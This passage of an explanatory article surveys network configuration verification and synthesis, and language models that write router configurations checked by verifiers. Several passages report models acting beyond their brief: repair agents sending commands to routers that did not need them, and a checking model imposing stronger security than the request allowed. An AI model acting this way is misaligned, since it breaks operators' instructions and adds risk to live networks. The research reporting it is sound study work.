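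These models also omit hardware faults. Krentsel and colleagues saw a router whose forwarding chip did not contain the entries its software had computed. Virtual routers would not have shown this, because they run the software without the chip.

A verifier may also ignore part of the configuration. The same researchers gave Batfish six simplified configurations of 62 to 82 lines, and it failed to recognise between 38 and 42 lines in each. Many of those lines control things like fans and indicator lights, which don't affect forwarding. Others can affect it because they switch on MPLS, a method of forwarding packets by label instead of by destination address. After a total parsing failure, the operator at least knows that there is no verdict, but after a partial one the verifier can still report "holds".

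### When the check itself fails

On 4 October 2021, a failed check contributed to a worldwide outage of Facebook's (now Meta's) services. According to Facebook's (2021) engineering account, engineers doing routine maintenance ran a command to assess the capacity of the backbone, the network that connects the company's data centres, and the command disconnected the whole backbone. An audit tool should have blocked the command, but the tool had a bug.

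An automatic safety rule then made the outage worse. The company's smaller facilities host DNS servers, which translate names such as facebook.com into addresses. If these servers can't reach the data centres, they withdraw the BGP announcements for their own addresses. This is sensible when one facility has a bad connection, since users can reach another. With the backbone down, all the servers withdrew their announcements at once, and the rest of the internet could no longer find Facebook's servers. The loss of DNS also disabled many of the internal tools that engineers normally use to investigate outages.

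Facebook has not published the command or the bug, and a spokesman told Communications of the ACM that the company had nothing to add, so outsiders cannot judge how closely the audit tool resembled a configuration verifier. But any automatic check could fail in the same way. If engineers rely on a tool to stop dangerous changes, a bug in it may go unnoticed until someone submits a dangerous change.

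Checking systems can also cause problems. Gao and colleagues describe how an emulated router at ByteDance sent its log messages to the system that monitors the real network. That system couldn't distinguish them from real router logs and raised false alarms about links being down. ByteDance's emulator also has to adapt production configurations before its virtual routers will accept them, so the tested files differ slightly from the deployed ones.

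### Emulation, staged rollout and rollback

Operators add further layers because different methods miss different faults:

| Layer | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Emulation before the change | Undocumented vendor behaviour and features that the verifier doesn't support | Congestion, hardware faults and environments that nobody tried |
| Staged rollout | Faults that appear under real traffic on the first few routers | Faults that appear only after a later failure or announcement |
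| Automatic rollback | Faults that trigger an alarm or cut off access to a router | Faults that nobody measures |

ByteDance's emulator, Crescent, runs all the core routers and a sample of the rest, which together make up less than 2% of the company's devices. ByteDance focuses on core routers because over 90% of past incidents caused by changes happened on core devices. Incidents per thousand changes fell steadily after the company introduced Crescent in late 2020, and fell further after mid-2022, when it made emulation mandatory for critical changes. The number of changes grew quickly over the same period, so part of the decline may reflect a larger share of routine changes.

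Gao and colleagues also use Crescent to disable links and devices in the copy, which exposes faults that would otherwise appear only during a real failure. Doing this, they found a border router that was missing a configuration line, which would have made packets loop after certain link failures. They acknowledge that these tests don't cover all failures.

In a staged rollout, engineers install a change on a few routers, watch the network, and continue only if nothing goes wrong. Because this uses real hardware and traffic, it can reveal an overloaded link or a faulty chip. It limits the damage only if the effects stay close to the routers that changed. Cloudflare's route leak in January 2026 came from a change to one router in Miami, so there was no smaller first stage.

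Automatic rollback restores the old configuration if a test fails or if nobody confirms the new one in time. On Juniper routers, an engineer can install a change like this:

```
commit confirmed 5
```

The router goes back to the previous configuration after five minutes unless the engineer confirms the change. The timer runs on the router itself, so it works even if the change has cut the engineer off. The router also restores the saved file, which is safer than reversing a change by hand. In ByteDance's second incident, re-enabling the group looked like an exact reversal but left lines missing.

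Restoring a configuration file doesn't always restore the network's behaviour. Suppose a bad change in the DISAGREE network shuts down router 2's direct link, and a rollback restores the original file two minutes later. The link comes back, but both routers now send their traffic over router 1's link, bypassing the firewall. To return the network to its original state, an engineer would have to briefly interrupt router 1's direct link.

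## Can configurations be generated so that they are correct from the start?

They can, in a limited sense. A synthesizer is a program that builds a configuration from a specification, using a method meant to ensure that every configuration it returns satisfies the specification. Computer scientists call this correctness by construction. The guarantee applies to the synthesizer's model of routing, and real routers can behave differently from that model, just as they can from a verifier's. The synthesizer must also choose the many details that the specification leaves open.

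### Compiling path rules into BGP policies

*Don't Mind the Gap* (Beckett, Mahajan and colleagues, 2016) introduced Propane, a language in which an operator writes rules about the paths traffic should take. Its compiler turns the rules into BGP policies for each router. Beckett and Mahajan note in their slides that without such a tool, engineers have to set consistent preferences on every link, tag incoming routes, and write the import and export filters themselves.

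Suppose router S can reach a border router E through either M or N, and E connects to providers A and B:

```
      M           A
    /   \       /
  S       E
    \   /       \
      N           B
```

Each router has its own AS number, a common design in data centres, so M and N pass E's routes on to S. The operator wants traffic from S to leave through A, and to use B only when A is unavailable. In simplified notation, the rule is:

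```
S (M|N) E A   >>   S (M|N) E B
```

Each side is a regular expression, a pattern that describes a set of sequences. Here (M|N) means "M or N", and >> means the paths on the left take priority.

Routes travel in the opposite direction to packets, so the compiler reverses each pattern. It then converts the pattern into an automaton, a small machine that takes in router names one at a time and records how much of the pattern they have matched. Next, it combines the automata with the topology into a *product graph*. Each node pairs a router with a stage of progress through a pattern, and an edge exists only if the network has the link and the pattern allows the step:

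```
A → E(a) → M(a) or N(a) → S(a)
B → E(b) → M(b) or N(b) → S(b)
```

Any walk from A or B to S in this graph is a path that exists in the network and that the rule permits. Each of the operator's routers appears twice, once for routes from A and once for routes from B.

The compiler must now rank the two copies of each router. Link failures matter here because a BGP router ranks routes by fixed local rules, without information about which distant links are down. Ranking E(a) above E(b) is safe because both copies lead to the same routers. If B's route can get from E to S, A's route can too, whichever links have failed.

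A slightly different rule fails this check:

```
S M E A   >>   S N E B
```

Now A's route may continue only to M, and B's only to N. Suppose the link between S and M goes down. The path through N and B still works, but the failure isn't visible to E, so E keeps preferring A's route, and it announces only the route it uses. N has to reject that route, so S ends up with no route. If E preferred B's route, S would use B even when nothing had failed. No ranking at E works in both cases, so the compiler has to reject the rule. In a 2019 retrospective, also called *Don't Mind the Gap*, Beckett and colleagues explain that BGP can't implement every set of paths that a regular expression can describe, and that Propane notifies users when BGP can't implement their policy.

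For the original rule, the output would look roughly like this:

```
E:      from A: local preference 101, send to M and N
        from B: local preference 100, send to M and N
M, N:   accept these routes from E, send them to S
S:      accept these routes from M and N, send them to nobody
```

When a router must distinguish which copy of itself a route belongs to, the compiler adds a community that records the copy. According to *Don't mind the gap*, the compiled policies satisfy the operator's rules under every combination of failures, and the compiler scales to hundreds or thousands of routers.

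### Filling in the blanks

NetComplete (El-Hassany, Tsankov and colleagues, 2018) leaves more of the configuration to the operator, who writes a partial configuration with blanks. An SMT solver then searches for values that make the whole network satisfy the requirements.

In the three-router network, the operator might leave two local preferences blank:

```
route-map FROM-A permit 10
 set local-preference [x]

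route-map FROM-B permit 10
 set local-preference [y]
```

The requirement is that when both providers announce a destination, traffic goes through A. The higher local preference wins, so the constraint is simply

```
x > y
```

Each value can be anything from 0 to 2³² − 1, which gives about 9 × 10¹⁸ solutions. The solver may return 101 and 100, or 4,000,000,000 and 12, and a verifier would accept any of these solutions.

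The solver's choice of values can still matter. Cisco routers give a route a local preference of 100 unless the configuration sets another value, so the customer's own routes have 100. Suppose A announces the customer's prefix by mistake. If x = 101, R3 prefers A's route to the customer's and sends the customer's traffic out through A, but if x = 99 and y = 98, it doesn't. The specification doesn't cover this case, so both solutions are correct and the solver could return either one. An operator who anticipates the problem can prevent it by adding the constraint 100 > x.

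A "no solution" result can also be useful. If both routers used the same route map with a single blank, the constraint would become x > x, which no value satisfies, and the operator would learn that the two providers need separate settings. In general, though, the result means only that no way of filling the given blanks meets the given requirements in the tool's model. The requirements may conflict, or the operator may have left too few blanks.

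For a configuration c that the synthesizer does return, the guarantee is:

```
for every environment e that the tool covers,
    M(c, e) satisfies S
```

S is the specification and M is the tool's model of the routing protocols. The guarantee also assumes that the synthesizer's code has no bugs, and such bugs are a concern in practice.

### Synthesis in Meta's data centres

*Practical Intent-driven Routing Configuration Synthesis* (Ramanathan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes Aura, a system that Meta had by then used in some of its data centres for over two years. Engineers specify which paths routes may take and which paths are preferred, and a compiler produces BGP configurations for every switch. (Data-centre switches run routing protocols, so they act as routers.) Aura covers everything from the server racks up to the switches that connect to the backbone, but it doesn't cover the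 backbone itself, ACLs, or splitting traffic in unequal shares.

Aura is designed mostly to handle constant change. Switches leave service for maintenance or after failures, and Meta recorded about 745,000 such events in August 2022. Changing a switch's configuration takes around 4.5 hours on average, because engineers first move traffic off the switch and then test it before returning it to service.

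Aura therefore installs configurations for many situations in advance and uses communities to select among them. Switches with the same role are interchangeable, so a small set of abstract paths, such as "rack switch, fabric switch, rack switch", describes most of what a data centre needs. Aura adds backup paths that preserve connectivity after up to two failures. Each switch tags the routes it announces with its own state, and its neighbours avoid those routes when it is under maintenance. An engineer can try a new policy by changing the tag on one destination's announcements, and undo it by restoring the old tag, without reconfiguring the switches in between.

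Ramanathan and colleagues replayed a year of real policy changes in a simulation. With Propane, the median change would have reconfigured 46.8% of all switches on average. With Aura, the figure was 2.1% even at the 90th percentile.

Colleagues also reviewed policies faster in Aura's language, taking 3.6 days on average, against 8 days for raw BGP configurations in regions without Aura. The policies in the two groups differed, so Aura may not account for the whole gap. Meta made one change both ways, which gives a closer comparison. After the October 2021 outage, engineers wanted backup paths through switches under maintenance. In Aura, this took four lines and less than an hour to implement. In the other regions, three experienced engineers needed 30 days and six rounds of review. The hour may not include review, but the difference is still very large.

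Meta tests Aura's compiler rather than proving it correct. It loads the compiler's output onto emulated switches in a small copy of a data centre and compares the resulting routes with the specified paths. The tests exposed two faults in the switches' BGP software and nine kinds of compiler error, such as leaking prefixes beyond their intended area. They missed a mistake in the specification itself. An engineer wanted to direct traffic to a server but entered an address that belonged to a switch. The routes spread as specified, and traffic for the switch went to the server.

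Aura avoids some arbitrary choices by prompting the engineer. Suppose a policy ranks four paths as P1 > P2 > P4 and leaves out P3. If the compiler gave P3 a default preference of 100, P3's rank would depend on the preferences it assigned to the others. P3 would tie with P1 if those were 100, 50 and 25, but with P2 if they were 200, 100 and 50. Instead, the compiler prompts the engineer to rank P3, which it can do because P3 is on its list of paths. It would not prompt the engineer about a case like provider A's mistaken announcement, which appears nowhere in the specification.

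*Matryoshka* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a broader system, which Meta now uses to generate the configurations of all its data-centre networks from high-level descriptions. The system assigns ports, addresses and BGP sessions for nearly 900 networks of 18 types, and takes routing policy as an input. Over a recent year, 95.4% of its outputs passed a separate set of checks. The checks kept the other 589 off the production network because they violated rules, such as those on port speeds or routing policy.

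Those checks matter because a compiler can spread one error widely. In 2020, a bug in Matryoshka deleted all the IPv6 prefixes for links between fabrics in a region, which put every fabric switch there at risk of misconfiguration. Cai and colleagues also found it hard to write independent checks for prefixes that Matryoshka itself generates, since nobody knows in advance exactly what they should be. They suggest looser rules, such as ones based on naming conventions or prefix lengths.

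### Why many operators don't use synthesis

Adoption outside companies like Meta is harder to measure. For *AED*, Abhashkumar, Gember-Jacobson and Akella (2020) interviewed or surveyed operators of 58 networks. About two-thirds of the operators surveyed generated changes from templates, but only a third synthesized any changes from high-level specifications, and none of those ran small networks. That figure may overstate how much operators rely on synthesis, since one operator they interviewed used it for route filters and made every other change by hand.

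Propane handles only BGP, while most networks also use OSPF, static routes and ACLs, so engineers still have to write part of the configuration themselves. They then have to read and debug generated and handwritten lines together. In a survey of operators, 90% called it very important to keep configurations similar across devices with similar roles, and 61% said the same about avoiding certain protocols or features. A solver can meet every routing requirement while using the value 101 on one border router and 4,000,000,000 on the next, but few engineers would want to maintain the result.

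*CEGS* (2025) makes a related criticism, that synthesizers can't take an example from a configuration manual and adapt it to a different topology, as an engineer can. It uses a neural network to find suitable examples and a language model to write the configuration.

Mahajan, one of Propane's developers, argues in his 2024 keynote *The bane of network operations* that synthesis tools are too static for networks that change all the time. He asks what happens when the topology or policy changes, when a new type of device arrives, or when engineers need to work around a router's bug. He conjectures that this is why tools that have engineers state the desired result lose out to tools that have them spell out the steps, and that a poor abstraction is worse than none. In another talk, *A decade of network verification*, he adds that most networks have little automation and few people with software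 expertise, so Meta's experience may not transfer to them.

Some later tools address parts of this. Propane/AT, a successor to Propane, generates one template for each role, such as "rack switch", instead of a separate policy for each device. Using templates made compilation up to 100 times faster for data centres and allows some topology changes without reinstalling every configuration. In their retrospective, Beckett and colleagues concede that Propane/AT has no mechanism for changing the policy. How to introduce Propane into an existing network is also unsolved. A tool could list every path the network currently uses and treat the list as the specification, but the list would be very long, and a shorter description would probably permit paths that the network doesn't use today.

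AED, the tool that Abhashkumar and colleagues built after their survey, starts from the existing configuration and looks for a suitable edit. In their example, a router has this packet filter:

```
deny    from 3.0.0.0/16 to anywhere
permit  from anywhere   to anywhere
```

Hosts in 3.0.0.0/16 must not reach 1.0.0.0/16, and the filter enforces this. Now the operator also wants them to reach 2.0.0.0/16. Deleting the "deny" line would meet the new requirement but break the old one. Adding a line above it satisfies both:

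```
permit  from 3.0.0.0/16 to 2.0.0.0/16
```

AED gives the solver a variable for each line it could remove or add. Every solution must satisfy the forwarding requirements, which are hard constraints. The operator's other wishes, such as changing as few routers as possible, are soft constraints, and the solver satisfies as many of these as it can. These wishes can conflict. For example, if several routers share the filter above, editing it on only one router keeps the number of changed routers low but leaves the copies different. The operator can give each wish a weight to settle such conflicts. AED has been shown to work only on networks much smaller than Meta's, handling tens of routers and hundreds of requirements in under a minute.

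Matryoshka instead recompiles each network from scratch after every change. Cai and colleagues argue that incremental methods accumulate special code for each kind of update. The same input always gives the same output, and Matryoshka checks that switches outside the scope of a change keep their old configurations. This probably works because Meta's engineers edit the high-level description rather than the generated configurations. Where people also edit routers by hand, recompiling could erase their changes, so AED's approach seems a better fit.

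### Compared with a checked language model

A language model can also write the configuration, with a verifier deciding whether to accept it. If the verifier is sound and covers the same environments as the synthesizer, an accepted configuration has the same formal guarantee from either source. The differences lie elsewhere:

| | Synthesizer | Language model with a verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to produce a configuration | May prove that none exists within the given blanks and model | Shows only that the model didn't find one |
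| Features it can use | Those that its developers have modelled | Potentially any, but the verdict covers only those that the verifier models |
| Choices the specification leaves open | Solver's choice, default values or a question to the operator | Patterns from the training data and the prompt |
| Software that must be correct | The synthesizer, unless a separate tool checks its output | The verifier |

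A separate check is therefore useful for a synthesizer, but only if it doesn't have the same errors as the synthesizer. A verifier built on the same model of BGP would repeat any error in that model. Meta's emulated switches run the real switch software, so testing on them exposed faults in the BGP software as well as in the compiler.

A language model may well do better than a solver on points the specification doesn't cover. Many networks give customers' routes a higher local preference than providers' routes, and a model trained on such configurations might do the same without being asked. That would protect the three-router network from A's mistaken announcement. But the same tendency to make unrequested choices may also have caused the overwritten addresses in NetConfArena.

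## Can a verifier's error reports lead a language model to a correct configuration?

A verifier's error reports often lead a language model to a correct configuration, especially when they identify the faulty lines and the model can already fix that kind of error. Successful attempts usually need few retries. In one study of cloud configurations, nearly every task that GPT-4o solved took at most one retry, and most of the others used up all their attempts. Results for network repair are more mixed. When researchers isolated the effect of verifier feedback, they found far fewer regressions but little or no increase in successful repairs.

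### How the loop works

Mondal and colleagues call the method verified prompt programming. In their design for networks with several routers, the loop has these steps:

1. The model drafts a configuration from a written request.
2. Batfish parses the files and reports any lines with invalid syntax.
3. A topology checker compares the interfaces, addresses and BGP neighbours in the files with a machine-readable description of the network.
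4. A verifier checks the routing policy, for example with Batfish's search over route maps.
5. If a check fails, a short script turns the error into plain English and sends it to the model, which revises the configuration.
6. The checks start again. The loop ends when everything passes or after too many attempts, and a person takes over.

The script in step 5, which Mondal and colleagues call a "humanizer", fills in a template for each kind of error. For example, if R2's route map towards provider B failed to reject A's routes, a verifier would return an example route and its attributes. The script would turn this into a sentence that names the route map, the tag 100:1, and the action the route map should have taken.

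The checks start with syntax errors and missing parts because these can hide policy errors. They have to start again after every revision, because GPT-4 sometimes broke the syntax while correcting a policy error and occasionally reintroduced an error it had already fixed.

### The first experiment

Mondal and colleagues tried this in February and March 2023. They had no programming access to GPT-4, so they pasted the generated prompts into ChatGPT by hand and never built the automatic system.

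Mondal and colleagues' first task was to translate a Cisco configuration into Juniper's language. This requires no separate specification, since the original file already defines the correct behaviour. The tool Campion compared the two versions and reported differences, such as a missing route map or a changed OSPF cost. The generated prompts were enough to fix six of the eight kinds of error they list.

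One of the other two errors concerned which routes the router passes into BGP from other sources. GPT-4 usually changed nothing in response to the automatic prompt, but it fixed the error when a person told it to add "from bgp" conditions to the policies. The other error was in a list meant to match prefixes of length 24 or more. GPT-4 usually left out the length condition, and when asked to correct this, it sometimes invented syntax that Juniper routers don't accept.

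The second task was to implement a no-transit policy on a star-shaped network of six routers (seven in the preprint by Mondal and colleagues). R1, in the centre, connects to the customer, and each of the other routers connects to a different provider.

To measure how much work the loop saves, the researchers define leverage:

```
leverage = automated prompts / human prompts

translation:  20 / 2 = 10
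no-transit:   12 / 2 = 6
```

Both figures come from single runs. Leverage also counts every automated prompt as one that a person would otherwise have written, but an engineer might fix several errors at once or edit the file directly. It can make a worse model look better. A model that needs 40 automated prompts and 2 human ones has a leverage of 20, while one that needs a single prompt of each kind has a leverage of 1. Mondal and colleagues note in the preprint that leverage would fall if a future model, "say GPT-6", wrote nearly perfect configurations.

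Leverage also doesn't count preparation. The researchers wrote standing instructions to prevent common mistakes, including one to use the keyword "additive" whenever a route map adds a community. Without that instruction, GPT-4 tended to write configurations that erased existing communities, even when asked to "add" one. For an operator, the number of human prompts and the preparation time are probably more informative than leverage.

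### A correct counterexample that didn't help

In the no-transit task, R1 had to tag routes according to the router they came from, and then keep routes from R3, R4, R5 and R6 away from R2. GPT-4 wrote the tagging rules correctly. Its filter towards R2 looked like this, with clearer names:

```
route-map TO-R2 deny 10
 match community VIA-R3
 match community VIA-R4
 match community VIA-R5
 match community VIA-R6
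route-map TO-R2 permit 20
```

The list VIA-R3 matches the tag for routes from R3, VIA-R4 the tag for routes from R4, and so on. Batfish treats several "match community" lines in one rule as conditions that must all hold, so the two meanings differ:

```
GPT-4's filter drops a route if:   tag3 and tag4 and tag5 and tag6
The policy requires:               tag3 or  tag4 or  tag5 or  tag6
```

A route from R3 normally carries only R3's tag. Rule 10 therefore doesn't match it, and rule 20 lets it through to R2. The same happens to routes from the other three routers, so the filter blocks almost nothing.

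Batfish found a counterexample, a route with R3's tag that the route map permits. The counterexample was correct and identified the right route map, but GPT-4 still didn't fix the error. A person had to ask it to put each condition in a separate rule:

```
route-map TO-R2 deny 10
 match community VIA-R3
route-map TO-R2 deny 20
 match community VIA-R4
route-map TO-R2 deny 30
 match community VIA-R5
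route-map TO-R2 deny 40
 match community VIA-R6
route-map TO-R2 permit 50
```

An example of the difference in the standing instructions hadn't helped either.

A counterexample shows that a configuration is wrong for one route, but several mistakes could produce the same result. The list could contain the wrong tag, or the rules could be in the wrong order. If GPT-4 treated the four lines as alternatives, the counterexample would not have revealed that misunderstanding. The human prompts that worked, here and in the translation task, described the edit to make.

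*Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (Jouini, 2026) found the same limitation with Terraform, a tool that sets up cloud services from configuration files. Terraform's error messages can identify an invented setting without giving the correct one. Invented settings accounted for 27 of the 69 tasks that a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, still failed after several retries.

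Some loops therefore give the model instructions for fixing a failure. In *GraphCue for SDN Configuration Code Synthesis* (2025), a program starts the network in containers, applies the model's configuration and tests it. If two routers fail to form a connection, the next prompt contains a neighbour definition with the required parameters. If one endpoint can't reach another, the prompt contains instructions to change addresses or how routes pass between protocols. This should help with failures the developers anticipated, but a failed reachability test can have many causes, so the suggested fix may be wrong.

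### Why feedback about one router worked better

Mondal and colleagues had first given GPT-4 the no-transit policy for the whole network at once. The model proposed two strategies, filtering routes by the networks they had crossed and stopping the customer's router from announcing one provider's prefixes to another. After fixing the syntax and topology, the researchers gave GPT-4 a counterexample packet, as a network-wide verifier like Minesweeper would. It kept switching between incorrect strategies.

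When a packet can get from one provider to another, there are many possible repairs. Suppose R2's provider can send packets to R3's provider. The route that made this possible entered at R3, went through R1 and left at R2. Each router could have rejected it on import or export, so there are six places for a filter. Some of these filters would cause other damage. For example, if R1 rejected the route on import, the customer would lose its route to R3's provider.

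The researchers then switched to a separate policy for each router, as in Lightyear's modular proofs. Each failed check now concerned one route map, such as R1's export rules towards R2, so the model no longer had to choose where to make the repair. A person had already made that choice by assigning each router its role. Somebody must also confirm that the local policies together imply the global one. Mondal and colleagues did this by simulating the whole network in Batfish at the end, which covers one environment. They note that Lightyear's proof method could replace the simulation.

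*CloudFix* (2025) measures the benefit of locating the fault in a different kind of file, the access policies that set who may do what in Amazon's cloud. The model had to repair 282 policies so that each gave the right answer on a list of requests to allow or deny. With 10 requests, locating the faulty part first raised the share of policies fully repaired from 48.2% to 84.0%. With 30, the share rose from 22.3% to 54.3%. With 50, the number of full repairs rose from zero to only seven. Locating the fault helped a lot, but the model still repaired fewer policies as the number of requests grew.

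### What newer loops achieve

*CEGS*, the 2025 system that adapts examples from configuration manuals, produced correct configurations for a network of 1,094 devices without human help. An earlier language-model system was more than 30 times slower on average, even with help from experts. The difference may be partly because a suitable example gives the model knowledge that an error message lacks.

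Two studies from 2026 show more directly what feedback contributes. Jouini tested models on 186 Terraform tasks with three automatic checks, none of which uses a language model. The checks test whether the file is valid, whether Terraform can turn it into a plan, and whether it meets a written policy. The models could look up documentation, and in the loop they had up to three retries.

Asadli and colleagues used the repair tasks from Cornetto, where the best model had fully repaired only about a quarter of the networks in single attempts. They compared their 30-step agents with and without the ability to run Batfish at any point. Each Batfish run listed the properties that the agent had restored, left broken or newly broken.

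| Model | Measure of success | Success without feedback | Success with feedback | Regressions without feedback | Regressions with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (Jouini) | Tasks that pass all checks | 70.4% | 84.4% | Not measured | Not measured |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B (Jouini) | Tasks that pass all checks | 45.7% | 62.9% | Not measured | Not measured |
| GPT-5 mini (Asadli and colleagues) | Fix score | 45.2% | 40.8% | 4.4% | 1.3% |
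| Qwen3.5-9B (Asadli and colleagues) | Fix score | 18.6% | 20.0% | 5.6% | 2.9% |

In Jouini's tests, 83% of GPT-4o's tasks passed within two attempts and 16% used all four. The smaller model benefited more from extra retries and averaged 2.35 attempts per task. *IaC-Guard-V* (2026), which repairs security faults in similar files, allows only two retries because preliminary tests showed diminishing returns after that. Operators could reasonably set a low retry limit and call in a person sooner.

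Jouini also counted failures at each stage. With retries, GPT-4o's invalid files fell from 27 to 8 and its planning failures from 19 to 7, but its policy failures rose from 9 to 14 because more files got as far as the policy check. When Jouini put the full text of the policy in the prompt, only 3 policy failures remained and the pass rate rose to 93.0%. Most of the 14 policy failures therefore came from requirements that the model hadn't seen, which is a good reason to give it the specification at the start.

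For GPT-5 mini, Batfish's feedback cut the regression rate by about 70% but also lowered the fix score. Asadli and colleagues suggest that checking makes the model edit more cautiously. Verifier calls also use up steps that the agent could have spent on repairs. When the researchers supplied all the files at the start, which saved the agent the steps of looking them up, its fix score with feedback rose to 49.1% and its regression rate stayed at 1.3%. Qwen3.5-9B did worse with all the files supplied, probably because it struggled to find the relevant lines in so much text.

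Even 49.1% is modest, since the agent could consult the same verifier that scored its work. Agents also tended to use all their steps, and allowing more steps raised the regression rate for Qwen3.5-9B. An agent that runs out of steps submits whatever it has, so a loop like this doesn't guarantee a pass. If the final check fails, an engineer at least gets a list of what is still broken.

Repair loops can also change more than necessary. In *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?*, Zhang, Huang and Qiu (2026) planted three faults, each on a single router of a small emulated network, and ran each case three times with one round of repair. All nine repairs succeeded, whereas none of the nine runs without a repair round did. But every repair sent configuration commands to all three routers, although only one was known to need them. Some of those commands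 may have only repeated existing settings, but on a live network, sending commands to extra routers still adds risk, particularly if the checks cover only the properties the task mentions.

### When the checker is a language model

A language model can also check configurations without a formal specification, and it can comment on matters that a verifier doesn't model. *Config But Verify! ReGeNet* gives the example of a request to add three computers to a switch with no free ports. One agent proposes connecting them to the department's router. A second agent objects that this goes against normal design practice and recommends adding another switch. Batfish would not flag the first plan unless someone had written a rule against it.

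The measured benefit was small. ReGeNet reports tests on ten scenarios based on Cisco training exercises, scored out of 100. With GPT-4.1-mini, which doesn't reason at length before answering, adding the second agent raised the average score from 87.26 to 88.25. With o4-mini, a reasoning model, the score went from 87.62 to 87.43, which isn't a significant change. The paper suggests that reasoning and checking partly overlap, since a reasoning model may already catch some of its own errors. The same model served as both agents in each test, so it may have missed the same errors twice.

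The checker rejected the first attempt in 20% of cases. The revision then improved the score in only 33% of those cases for GPT-4.1-mini and 27% for o4-mini. The researchers examined 32 cases in which checking had lowered the score:

| Main cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| The checker found a real fault but suggested a bad fix | 10 |
| The grader judged the two versions inconsistently | 8 |
| The checker pushed for stronger security than the request allowed | 6 |
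| The checker objected to a correct configuration | 5 |
| The model lost correct parts while rewriting | 3 |

In one example of the security problem, the request specified a plain-text password and the model stored a hashed one. Hashing is usually better practice, but an engineer who relies on the request would be wrong about the router's settings.

Another language model, GPT-4o, graded these results against a list of points for each scenario. Its scores correlated well with human grades in an earlier test (0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement). But nobody parsed the configurations or ran them in an emulator, and the researchers developed the prompts and scoring lists on the same ten scenarios. A one-point gain is therefore weak evidence that more networks would work.

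Sarıdaş, Salan and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-driven Multi-Agent LLM Framework with Task Decomposition for Beyond 5G Auto-Configuration*, used a better test. They had GPT-OSS-120B configure a 5G base station and counted a success only if the configuration matched the request and the station started without errors in an emulator. When the model wrote the whole file in one pass, adding a checking agent raised the average success rate by 8.2%. One of the ten requests, where success went from 39% to 89%, accounts for more than half of that gain. When the agents wrote and checked the file in separate blocks and regenerated only the faulty ones, success reached 94.4%. This took 80 seconds on average, compared with 46 for the single-pass version.

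The checker in that system looks for missing parameters, values outside the permitted range and conflicts between settings. An ordinary program can also check many of these things. Zhang and colleagues compared a small program with checkers based on GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, giving each 30 files of evidence about whether a network change had worked. Of these files, 24 contained a planted defect, such as an outdated snapshot or router output that later output contradicted. Both model-based checkers accepted all 24 defective files, while the program rejected them all and accepted the six sound ones.

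The researchers wrote the program specifically for those four types of defect, so it had an obvious advantage and wouldn't catch a fifth type. The language models' result is still striking. Each model gave the same answer all three times it reviewed a file, so repeating the review wouldn't have exposed these errors.

Zhang and colleagues let the language model veto a change but not approve one that the rules reject. The model can still block a good change, and in their experiments it caught nothing that the rules had missed.

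### What a pass establishes

The same final message, "all checks passed", can mean very different things:

| Checker in the loop | What a pass establishes | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Search over single route maps | No route within the search limits breaks the local rules | The local rules may not add up to the network's policy |
| Batfish on the whole network | The listed properties hold in the simulated environment | Other announcements and failures |
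| A sound verifier such as Lightyear | The specification holds in every environment the verifier covers | Requirements missing from the specification and errors in the model |
| Emulation or trial deployment | The software accepted the files and passed the tests that ran | Situations that nobody tested |
| A language model | The model raised no objection | No property is certain to hold |

In Samdaliri and Yao's *PACE*, ChatGPT-5 wrote 1,000 firewall rules, and 963 passed a formal checker on the first attempt. The checker verifies that a rule doesn't block essential services or conflict with other rules, among other conditions. A rule that passes may still fail to stop the attack that prompted it. The system is also meant to return each violation to the model with advice on correcting it, but Samdaliri and Yao didn't measure whether this helps.

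Retries make any gap in the checks more important. Suppose each draft is correct with probability p, and the checks accept every correct draft as well as a share q of the wrong ones. If attempts are independent and the loop runs until one passes, the share of accepted configurations that are wrong is

```
(1 − p) q / (p + (1 − p) q)
```

Suppose the checks pass 10% of wrong configurations, and the model keeps drafting until one passes. If 80% of its drafts are right, about 2% of accepted configurations are wrong. If only 10% are right, 47% of accepted configurations are wrong. A single attempt at this harder task would produce a wrong configuration that passes only 9% of the time, because the checks would reject most drafts, but repeated attempts give wrong drafts more chances to pass. These figures assume that attempts are independent. In practice, good feedback should make later drafts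 more likely to be right, but feedback can also steer the model towards errors that the checks miss.

For the filter on R1, every counterexample to the local rule is a route that the filter permits but should deny, so the feedback could lead the model to deny everything. To prevent this, the specification must also require that the customer's routes get through, as in the three-router network. The operator's request may also have two readings, and Mondal, Bjørner and colleagues (2025) address this by asking the operator which one is right.

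## Can an operator's request be turned into a precise specification?

A short, clearly worded request can usually be turned into a precise specification. Current models translate single sentences about reachability into formal rules with very few errors. But when a request leaves a choice open, no translator can tell from the words alone which option the operator wants.

Translating a request into a specification can fail in two ways. In the first, *mistranslation*, the request is clear but the formal version is wrong. Suppose the operator of the three-router network writes "never announce A's routes to B", and the model produces a specification under which R1 never announces B's routes to A. In the second, *ambiguity*, the request has several possible readings. For example, "the providers can reach the customer" leaves open which link failures it covers. Better models should make fewer mistranslations,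 and a careful reader can spot one by comparing the specification with the request. A better model may also detect an ambiguity or guess the intended reading, but only the operator can confirm which reading was meant.

### How accurate are translations?

GPT-5.5 translated 99.2% of 500 network requests correctly in a test by Masood and Nofal (2026), in *Can You Check That?* Here is one request with its formal version:

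```
Traffic originating from barcelona can reach the subnet 100.0.9.0/24.

{"reachability": {"barcelona": ["100.0.9.0/24"]},
 "waypoint": {},
 "loadbalancing": {}}
```

The sentences come from NetConfEval and follow its fixed templates, so they are more regular than most real requests. Each requirement is about reachability, waypoints or load balancing, and the format cannot express link failures or priorities between rules.

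Requirements can also contradict each other. In Ferlin-Reiter's account of NetConfEval, GPT-4 caught nearly every direct contradiction, such as "s1 can reach h2" next to "s1 cannot reach h2". But when one requirement sent traffic from s1 to h2 through s2 and another kept s2 from reaching h2, it usually translated both without reporting a problem. An SMT solver could catch this afterwards by checking whether all the rules can hold at once.

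Translating requests into richer formal languages has been harder. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, cites a benchmark of planning problems in which 96.1% of translations were well formed, but only 24.8% of GPT-4o's had the right meaning. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models probably do better. The gap still matters, because a parser will reject malformed output but not a well-formed rule with the wrong meaning. The survey lists proving a translation correct as an open problem. It's hard to see what such a proof would start from, since an English sentence has no agreed formal meaning.

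### When one model writes both the configuration and the specification

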